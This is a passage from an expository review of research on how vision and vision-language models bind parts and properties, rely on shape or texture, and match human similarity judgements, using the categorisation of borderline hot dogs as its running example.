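A model can reject a caption like "the grass is eating the horse" without seeing the image, so a test that uses such captions may not measure whether the model sees how parts are arranged. In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had two text-only models, one that rates how plausible a sentence is and one that checks its grammar, each pick the caption with the higher score. On 9 out of 10 existing test tasks, one of these text-only models did better than the best of 17 CLIP models.

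They then built a replacement test with 7,512 cases. ChatGPT wrote wrong captions that sound natural, and people checked them against the pictures. The team also balanced the cases so that models couldn't pick the correct caption from plausibility or grammar alone. The text-only models now scored between 49% and 50%, about what guessing would give. The table shows how often CLIP models and people chose the correct caption for each kind of change.

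| How the wrong caption differs | A large OpenAI CLIP model | Best of the 17 models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| names a different object | 94% | 97% | 100% |
| gives a different property | 79% | 88% | 99% |
| gives a different relation | 65% | 75% | 97% |
| swaps two objects | 60% | 67% | 99% |
| swaps two properties | 62% | 75% | 100% |
| adds an object | 78% | 93% | 99% |
| adds a property | 72% | 86% | 99% |

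The models were good at detecting when a caption named the wrong object, but much worse at detecting when it had the right words in the wrong places. For hot dogs, a fair test would compare "a sausage in a bun" with "a sausage next to a bun", since both are ordinary. The closest test in the table is the row for a different relation, where even the best model was wrong a quarter of the time.

Hsieh and colleagues' criticism mostly doesn't weaken the earlier evidence against CLIP, because CLIP did badly even on tests whose answers could be guessed from the captions alone. It weakens the case for the proposed remedy more, because a model trained with scrambled captions can learn to recognize scrambled text without learning anything about pictures. This training raised the score on swapped words from 72% to 94% in the older style of test, but only from 63% to 76% on SugarCrepe. Further training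 without any altered captions was enough to raise the SugarCrepe score to 71%.

### Missing information or poor matching

CLIP may score low on these tests because its picture network never records the arrangement, or because both networks record it in ways that the comparison can't use. To find out where CLIP loses the arrangement, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) examined the pictures and texts separately in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*.

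Researchers tested CLIP on computer-generated scenes with two objects. When CLIP had to choose between a correct caption and one with the objects' properties swapped, it scored 56%, 51% and 50% on three datasets, which is close to guessing. The researchers then trained linear probes on CLIP's image embeddings alone to report the colour of a particular object, such as the cube, and tested them on colour-object pairs that weren't in the training data. On the simplest dataset, these probes were right 96% of the time, and similar probes on text embeddings were right 100% of the time.

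Someone who knew only which two colours were in the picture could guess an object's colour correctly half the time, so the 12% expected from random guessing among eight colours is too low a baseline. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained networks to record which properties were present without linking them to objects, and probes on these still reached 66% for pictures and 85% for texts. The probes on CLIP's pictures reached 96%, well above the 66%, which is good evidence that the picture network records which object has which colour. This record gets worse as scenes get more crowded, with the probes' accuracy falling from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many.

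The team also hid a red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. Removing the sphere would not change the list of colours and shapes in the picture. A probe still detected it more than 80% of the time in scenes with up to 35 objects, while matching pictures to captions did no better than guessing.

Both networks could record which colour goes with which part, and a comparison of their outputs could still miss it. Suppose the first two numbers in each output record that there is a sausage and a bun. The picture network uses its third number for the colours, with 1 for a brown sausage in a white bun and −1 for the reverse. The text network uses its fourth number for this.

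| | Representation | Similarity to the picture | Similarity after moving the fourth number to third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| picture: brown sausage, white bun | (1, 1, 1, 0) | | |
| caption: brown sausage, white bun | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| caption: white sausage, brown bun | (1, 1, 0, −1) | 0.67 | 0.33 |

CLIP multiplies the image's third number only by the text's third and the image's fourth only by the text's fourth, so it never compares the two records of the pairing. Koishigarina and colleagues fix this in much the same way as the last column does. They multiply the text's numbers by a matrix $A$, a grid of weights that can move and mix them, so that the comparison uses $v \cdot At$ instead of $v \cdot t$. They trained only this matrix, using captions with swapped words as wrong answers, and left both of CLIP's networks unchanged. Accuracy on the three collections rose to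 between 94% and 97%.

The matrix helped less with photographs. On SugarCrepe's swaps, it raised CLIP's score from 62% to 74%, about the same as retraining all of CLIP with altered captions (75%). The training captions came from the same photo collection as SugarCrepe, and with captions from another collection the score was only 68%. The matrix also made CLIP slightly worse at recognising single objects.

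These results are evidence against the claim that CLIP represents a picture only as a bag of concepts, at least for colours. CLIP's original scores are still a problem for anyone who uses it to match pictures with text. The two-object test by Lewis and colleagues was also harder, because it combined binding with new pairs of colour and shape. A hot dog depends on one object being inside another, and recovering a cube's colour with a probe doesn't show that the network represents containment. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) and *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) continue work on the wider question.

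### Cement bell peppers

In *Deciphering the Role of Representation Disentanglement*, Abbasi, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah tested CLIP models on familiar objects with unusual properties, which is a different challenge from unusual arrangements. The objects included a cement bell pepper and a straw bathtub. The researchers combined 140 adjectives with the names of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and used an image generator to make pictures of all 140,000 combinations. People then discarded any picture that didn't show both the object and the property.

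To make sure the combinations were new, the team searched four large collections of captioned pictures of the kind used to train CLIP models. They removed every combination whose two words appeared in the same caption, even if the words were unrelated. They also removed every picture that closely resembled one in the collections. About 21,000 combinations remained.

Each model had to pick the right combination from all 21,000. The team wrote 80 differently worded captions for each combination and averaged their representations, so that the result wouldn't depend on a single phrasing. The models in the main comparison scored roughly between 40% and 75%, while a random guess would almost never be right. CLIP models can therefore recognise many new combinations of object and property when the picture shows a single object, and Lewis and colleagues also found CLIP strong in this case. Models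 that represented the object and the property more separately tended to do better, though Uselis and colleagues point out that this is a correlation.

More training pictures didn't always help. One model trained on a filtered collection did better than one trained on the unfiltered version, which had 7 billion more pictures.

Hot dog is one of ImageNet's classes, so the generator must have received prompts for unusual hot dogs, including one made of cement. But a picture stayed in the test only if reviewers agreed that it showed the object. This is a sensible way to get reliable labels, but it removes pictures whose category is in doubt, much as ImageNet's own check did. A high score therefore shows that a model can name unusual hot dogs that people accept as hot dogs.

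### Animals with an extra leg

CLIP can only score descriptions that someone supplies. The vision-language models in chat assistants combine image processing with a language model, so they can write their own answers to questions. The language model has learned a lot from text about what things usually look like. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when a picture contradicts that knowledge.

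"Vision Language Models are Biased" tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini on altered pictures of familiar things, such as a puma with a fifth leg or an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe. The questions were neutrally worded, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" On 66 unaltered pictures, all five models named the subject and answered the counting questions correctly every time, but they did much worse on the altered ones.

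| Subject | What the team changed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| animals | added a leg | 2.12% |
| car and shoe logos | changed the number of stripes, circles or other parts | 6.13% |
| national flags | added or removed a star or stripe | 9.25% |
| chess pieces | removed or replaced one piece | 26.25% |
| game boards | added or removed a row or column | 2.26% |
| optical illusions | reversed the correct answer in half the pictures | 50.87% |
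| patterned grids | broke the pattern in one cell | 22.44% |

The models' average accuracy over the seven subjects was 17.05%. The illusions raise this average even though the models did no better than guessing on them, because those questions have only two possible answers. Overall, 75.70% of answers matched the usual form, such as four legs for a puma, and these made up about nine out of ten errors. When asked questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", the models correctly answered "no" for only 25.11% of the altered pictures.

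Vo and colleagues have some evidence that the models could see the extra leg. Probes trained on the image representations of vision-language models got the number of legs right 95.26% of the time. As with CLIP, the information appears to be present but not to reach the answer. A probe has the advantage of being trained on the exact question, though, so its accuracy shows only that the information is available.

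Removing the background raised average accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14% and cut the share of answers that gave the subject's usual form to 35.12%. Adding the subject's name to the picture lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points. Both results suggest the models answer from memory more often when they recognise the subject. Asking them to check their answers or rely only on the picture barely helped.

Prior knowledge can't explain all the errors. The patterned grids were new, so the models couldn't have read about them, but more than half of their wrong answers on these grids followed the pattern of the surrounding cells. Poor counting may also cause some errors, since models trained specifically to count reached 36.02% overall. People with limited time scored between about 45% and 96%, which suggests that some of the pictures are hard to judge at a glance.

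On some of the questions, accuracy rose to about 40% as the models wrote more reasoning text, then fell as the text grew longer still. Vo and colleagues attribute the fall to overthinking, but it could also be that the models write the most for the hardest pictures.

GPT-5 and Grok-4, then new, did similarly badly. All these models date from 2025, and companies have since released much more capable ones, so 17.05% does not measure what the best models of 2026 can do. Research on the subject has continued, and *CounterCount* (May 2026) examined how prior knowledge biases the counting of an object's parts.

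### Naming, describing and judging

These tests measure different abilities. A model may be able to name an object, describe its parts correctly, or judge whether a category applies to it, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. Suppose again that 60 people in 100 call the sausage in pretzel dough a hot dog. Four models could give these answers about it:

| Name | Description of the parts | Is it a hot dog? | Assessment |
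|---|---|---|---|
| hot dog | sausage in a split bun | yes | agrees with most people but describes a bun that isn't there |
| pretzel dog | sausage inside pretzel dough | yes | describes the parts correctly and agrees with most people |
| pretzel dog | sausage inside pretzel dough | no | describes the parts correctly and agrees with the minority |
| pretzel | plain pretzel | no | agrees with the minority only because it missed the sausage |

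An accuracy score based on the majority's answer would give full marks to the first two models and none to the others. But the third model sees the food better than the first does, and its only fault is giving the answer that 40 people chose instead of the one that 60 chose.

SugarCrepe's captions that replace an object mostly test naming, while those that swap words test description. Vo and colleagues' questions, including the yes-or-no ones, also test description, because they ask how many legs an animal has, not whether it is still a puma. Most people would presumably say a puma with five legs is still a puma, so a model that overlooks the extra leg names the animal correctly but miscounts its legs.

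This tendency could look like a successful extension of the hot dog category. A model that reports the usual form whenever something resembles a hot dog would classify the sausage in pretzel dough as a hot dog, as most people do in the example. It might also classify a carrot in a bun as a hot dog and describe the carrot as a sausage. This is a prediction from the results on animals and logos, since none of the tests above was designed to compare sausages in different kinds of bread.

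One could test whether a model registers how parts are arranged by asking about the parts and the category separately, using pictures that include a sausage beside a bun and a carrot inside one. This is harder with CLIP, which scores how well descriptions match a picture but can't answer questions. One could compare its scores for "a hot dog" and "not a hot dog", but Koishigarina and colleagues cite earlier findings that CLIP's text network handles negation poorly, so the two scores might be nearly the same. With a model that writes answers, its description of the parts helps to interpret its answer about the category. If it describes pretzel dough as a split bun, its "yes" applies to an ordinary hot dog and doesn't show whether it would also count one made with pretzel dough.

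## Which resemblances a trained network encodes

A model can recognise both the sausage and the pretzel dough and still class the food with either hot dogs or pretzels, depending on which is closer in its representation. The food has the long shape and filling of a hot dog but the brown, shiny surface of a pretzel. A network will tend to classify it as a hot dog if it encodes mainly outlines and as a pretzel if it encodes mainly surfaces. The result of the earlier calculation also depended on the representation, specifically on how bun-like the dough was in it.

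### A cat with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this with pictures that combined the shape of one category with the surface of another. They made the pictures with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. For example, a photograph of a cat repainted with elephant skin keeps the cat's shape but has grey, wrinkled skin.

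The team started with 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, from 16 categories such as cats, bottles and clocks. They chose only photographs that all four of their networks classified correctly, and combined them into 1,280 conflicting pictures. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The team told them that there was no right or wrong answer.

The shape bias is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either the shape or the texture:

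$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers} + \text{texture answers}}$$

Shape bias leaves out answers that match neither shape nor texture, so someone who gives 48 shape answers, 2 texture answers and 50 others has a shape bias of 96%. This matters because many of the pictures were hard for both people and networks to recognise.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, consistent with children's preference for shape when they learn words. The networks scored much lower: 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. ResNet-50 gave the image of a cat with elephant skin a 63.9% probability of being an Indian elephant. The next most probable classes were indri (a kind of lemur) and black swan.

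Geirhos and colleagues suspected that ImageNet was partly responsible, because texture alone is often enough to identify its pictures. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the correct label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of them. The team repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the label. The patch network scored only 10.0% when trained and tested on these pictures. ResNet-50, trained on the same pictures, reached a shape bias of 81%. The same network design can therefore learn to use mainly shape or mainly texture, depending on its training pictures.

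### Removing shape or texture

Those networks are now old, and researchers have since found less texture bias in vision transformers and more human-like use of shape in vision-language models. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, also dispute what the original experiment showed.

They object that the "textures" contained shapes. The texture for bottles, for instance, was a picture of many bottles side by side, so a network that answered "bottle" may have recognised small bottle shapes. The texture also covered the background, so the network had more texture than shape to use. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

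Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They smoothed away texture, removed colour, or cut the picture into squares and shuffled them. Shuffling 9 large squares mostly disrupts the overall shape, while shuffling 36 small ones also breaks up local shapes, such as the end of a sausage. The twenty human participants chose from written category names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original pictures.

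| | 9 squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

They conclude that older networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training greatly reduces this reliance. The result for 36 squares is good evidence that the basic ResNet-50 doesn't rely on texture alone. Shuffling leaves the texture inside each square intact, so a network that used only texture should have lost little accuracy, but this one lost 72%.

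The comparison between texture and shape is less convincing. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling 36 squares left about 18% of the shape. The network may have lost less accuracy from smoothing because smoothing removed less of the texture than shuffling removed of the shape. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the squares, as they acknowledge.

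Comparing people and networks on the same altered pictures is safer. Smoothing reduced people's accuracy by 2% and the basic ResNet-50's by 20%, so that network depended on texture more than people do. CLIP came closest to people overall. The 2018 result therefore doesn't show that the pretzel crust must determine a modern network's answer.

The kind of images a network is trained on also matters. ResNet-50 relied more on colour when Burgert and colleagues trained it on medical images, and more on texture when they trained it on aerial and satellite images, where texture is a sensible clue for recognising fields.

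### Learning from the odd one out

Two things can be alike in ways other than shape, texture and colour. A hot dog and a bowl of soup look different, but both are food. Psychologists can measure such resemblances by showing people three pictures and asking which is the odd one out. If someone sees a hot dog, a pretzel and a bowl of soup and picks the soup, they have judged the hot dog and the pretzel to be the most similar pair.

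In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; journal version in *Nature*, November 2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues used such answers to change networks' representations. They started with an existing collection of 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people about pictures of 1,854 objects.

A network can do the same task if one multiplies the representations of each pair of pictures number by number and adds up the products. The pair with the largest total is the most similar, and the remaining picture is the odd one out. Softmax turns the three totals into probabilities. This example uses invented totals:

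| Most similar pair | Total | Odd one out | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot dog and sausage in pretzel dough | 3 | pretzel | 0.57 |
| sausage in pretzel dough and pretzel | 2.5 | hot dog | 0.35 |
| hot dog and pretzel | 1 | sausage in pretzel dough | 0.08 |

Even 4.7 million answers cover few of the pictures a network might need to compare, so the team trained a "teacher" to imitate people. The teacher was a version of SigLIP, which learns from pictures and captions much as CLIP does. They left its network unchanged and learned a matrix $W$ and a list of constants $b$ to convert each representation $x$ into a new one:

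$$x' = Wx + b$$

Training adjusted $W$ and $b$ until the teacher's probabilities were close to estimates of how people's answers would divide. A penalty discouraged large changes to the representation, to preserve SigLIP's existing information about closely related objects. The teacher's agreement with people rose from 44.2% to 61.7%. Guessing would give 33.3%, and disagreement among people limits the score to about 66.7%.

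The team then sorted ImageNet pictures into clusters by similarity and made 10 million sets of three, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. They used the teacher to compute probabilities for each set and trained other networks to reproduce them, again with a penalty for moving too far from their original weights. No person had judged any of these sets, so errors in the teacher's predictions of human similarity judgments could pass to the other networks.

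### How much closer the networks came to people

To test the results, the team collected new answers from 473 people. Some sets showed three broadly different things, some showed three things from one category, and the rest showed two from one category and one from another. The table shows how often ViT-B, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet's labels, agreed with the majority answer. The "unadjusted teacher" is the same SigLIP model without the human answers. The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

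| Pictures | ViT-B at first | After copying the unadjusted teacher | After copying the human-like teacher | Gemini 2.5 Pro | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| three different categories | 36% | 56% | 68% | 61% | 62% |
| all from one category | 46% | 57% | 60% | 61% | 66% |
| two from one category, one from another | 89% | 92% | 94% | 90% | 89% |

The biggest gain, from 36% to 68%, was for broadly different things. Copying the unadjusted teacher accounted for 20 of those 32 points, so the human answers added about 12. For three things from one category, the human answers added only 3 points.

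A network can score above the figure for one person without being better than people at judging similarity. Suppose 60 people in 100 choose the pretzel as the odd one out and 40 choose the hot dog. A network whose output is always the pretzel matches the majority every time, whereas a randomly chosen person matches it 60% of the time. The network scores higher because it never gives the minority's answer.

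The training also made the networks' uncertainty more like people's. People tended to take longer to answer when a network's probabilities were more evenly spread. For broadly different things, this link was almost absent in the original networks and moderate after training. A network trained this way might at least be uncertain about the sausage in pretzel dough when people are.

### Learning from one example and recognising new varieties

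Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested whether the new representations helped classifiers that were given only one labelled picture per category. Accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and picture collection. One network's accuracy at recognising pet breeds rose to 2.7 times its original level.

In another test, closer to the hot dog problem, a classifier learned "dog" from some breeds, such as Dalmatians, and then had to recognise others, such as poodles. Every network improved on this test. A food version could train the classifier on frankfurters in buns and test it on other hot dogs. Everyone agrees that poodles are dogs, but somebody would first have to decide which other foods count as hot dogs.

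Accuracy also rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on *Natural Adversarial Examples*, the photographs chosen because classifiers mislabel them. The gains were less consistent for blurred or noisy pictures and for drawings and sculptures, where the SigLIP models became slightly worse.

Human judgements seem to help, but they don't explain all of the gains, much of which may again have come from copying a strong teacher. In learning from a single example, the human-like teacher gave better results than the other teacher in 80 of 110 cases, but the average improvement was small.

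### The same answer for different reasons

A person and a network can pick the same odd one out based on different properties of the objects. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024; journal version 2025), Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues tried to find out which properties each used. They took the 4.7 million human answers and generated 20 million more from VGG-16. From each set, they derived a short list of properties, or dimensions, that best predicted the answers. Each object has a non-negative number for each dimension, so one property can't cancel out another.

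The method found 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. Two raters, who didn't know whether a dimension came from people or the network, classified each one as mostly about appearance (such as "round" or "green"), mostly about meaning (such as "food-related"), or mixed. Most of the human dimensions were about meaning, while far more of the network's were about appearance or mixed. Four other networks showed the same tendency, though it was weaker in CLIP.

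A network dimension could differ from the human dimension it seemed to match. One looked like the human dimension for animals, but it was also high for cages and mesh and very low for some animals. The raters' labels therefore describe the network's dimensions only roughly.

To see which dimensions mattered for each choice, the team removed them one at a time and checked how the probabilities changed. In a sizable fraction of cases, people and the network made the same choice but relied on different dimensions. For example, a person might pair the sausage in pretzel dough with a hot dog because both are snacks to eat by hand, and a network because both are long and brown. Unlike the person, the network might also pair the hot dog with a rolled-up brown towel.

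Mahner and colleagues do not conclude that people recognise objects mainly by meaning. People judging similarity have time to think about what things are for, whereas recognising an object may depend much more on appearance. The results are therefore stronger evidence of a difference in similarity judgements than of a difference in recognition.

### Whether networks converge on human concepts

Some researchers expect such differences to shrink as networks improve. According to the Platonic representation hypothesis, capable networks converge on a shared representation of the world, even if their designs and training differ. According to the related natural abstraction hypothesis, many kinds of learner will find the same concepts because those concepts reflect how the world is organised.

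*Universal dimensions of visual representation* examined more than 200,000 dimensions in networks with varied designs and training tasks, and found some that the networks shared. The shared dimensions encoded meaning as well as simple visual patterns. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* likewise found that networks of different designs and sizes could match human judgements of shapes well. However, the best match was in the last layer of convolutional networks and in the middle layers of vision transformers trained on pictures and text, so similar representations don't always appear at the same depth.

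Muttenthaler and colleagues' results give mixed evidence for convergence. Among vision transformers trained on ImageNet's labels, the largest agreed with people about the original 1,854 objects only 34.8% of the time, compared with 39.3% for the smallest. Networks with different training also had quite different representations until the team trained them all to copy one teacher. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no such training, agreed with people about broadly different things nearly as much as people agreed with each other, and did better than the earlier Gemini 2.0 Flash. Perhaps convergence needs more varied training than ImageNet's labels provide.

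Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, argues that a network that recognises objects as well as people do need not have learned the same concepts. This disputes a common argument that it must have, because people need concepts to recognise objects. Freiesleben's reason is that training rewards a network for predicting the label, and many different features can be used to do that. To tell sweaters from shoes, for example, a network could use their shapes, shoelaces, a knitted texture that people ignore, or a background that happens to appear with one of them.

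Freiesleben's main evidence that networks use some non-human features is adversarial examples, pictures with small changes that make a classifier go wrong. In one case, noise too faint for people to notice makes a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. A network that used only human concepts shouldn't make that mistake. Freiesleben also cites Ilyas and colleagues, who found that some of the features behind such errors are reliable clues to the correct label in ordinary pictures, even though people don't use them.

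He accepts that networks learn some human concepts too. Researchers can find a direction in a network's representation that corresponds to "red", and moving a picture's representation along it changes how strongly the network predicts "fire engine". People can also reuse a trained network for new tasks with little extra data, which suggests that its features aren't just accidents of the original training data. Reuse is weaker evidence for human concepts, since a knitted texture that people ignore could be useful for many tasks.

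The two sides are partly talking about different things. Networks could converge on one another without converging on people, if they all learned the same useful textures. Freiesleben could therefore be right even if networks share features, and adversarial images like the panda don't rule out convergence between networks. The evidence so far seems to favour his modest conclusion that networks learn a mixture of human and non-human concepts. His further guess that useful non-human concepts probably outnumber human ones is much more speculative.

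He also points out that even the best possible predictor has a definite answer only for pictures that could occur in its data. As with Armstrong's distinctions, two such predictors could give different answers for a food outside those data.

### Why average similarity doesn't settle a borderline hot dog

If a network matched people's average similarity judgements exactly, it would encode that the sausage in pretzel dough is more like a hot dog than like a pretzel, but not whether it is similar enough to count as a hot dog. In the example with invented totals, the sausage in pretzel dough has a similarity of 3 to a hot dog. If two ordinary hot dogs have a similarity of 5, and a hot dog and a pretzel have a similarity of 1, any cut-off between 1 and 5 classifies the familiar foods correctly. The sausage in pretzel dough would count as a hot dog with a cut-off of 2 but not with a cut-off of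 4. The odd-one-out answers don't provide a cut-off, because nobody was asked what to call anything. Similarity also didn't fully match naming for Malt's containers.

An average can also hide disagreement between people. Suppose people rate a food's similarity to a typical hot dog from 0 to 1, and call it a hot dog if their rating is at least 0.6. In one group, 60% focus on the sausage and rate the food 0.9, while 40% focus on the bread and rate it 0.2. In another group, everyone rates it 0.62. Both groups average 0.62, but 60% of the first group and all of the second would call the food a hot dog. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that people may differ systematically from one another and between cultures, and that their method doesn't address this.

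They also note that their networks don't take context into account, though context can shift a category's boundary, as it did for Labov's cups and bowls. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) addresses this problem.

A more practical difficulty is that the 4.7 million human answers cover less than half a percent of the about 1.06 billion possible sets of three among the 1,854 objects. Any particular set of three similar foods probably never came up, so the teacher has to infer the answer from other comparisons. This worked well for broad differences but less well for some narrow ones. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared their networks with people's similarity ratings within single categories and found clear gains for animals and cars but none for fruits, vegetables or furniture. They suspect that the original collection has fewer objects of those kinds. They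 didn't test sausages or breads, which could easily have the same problem.
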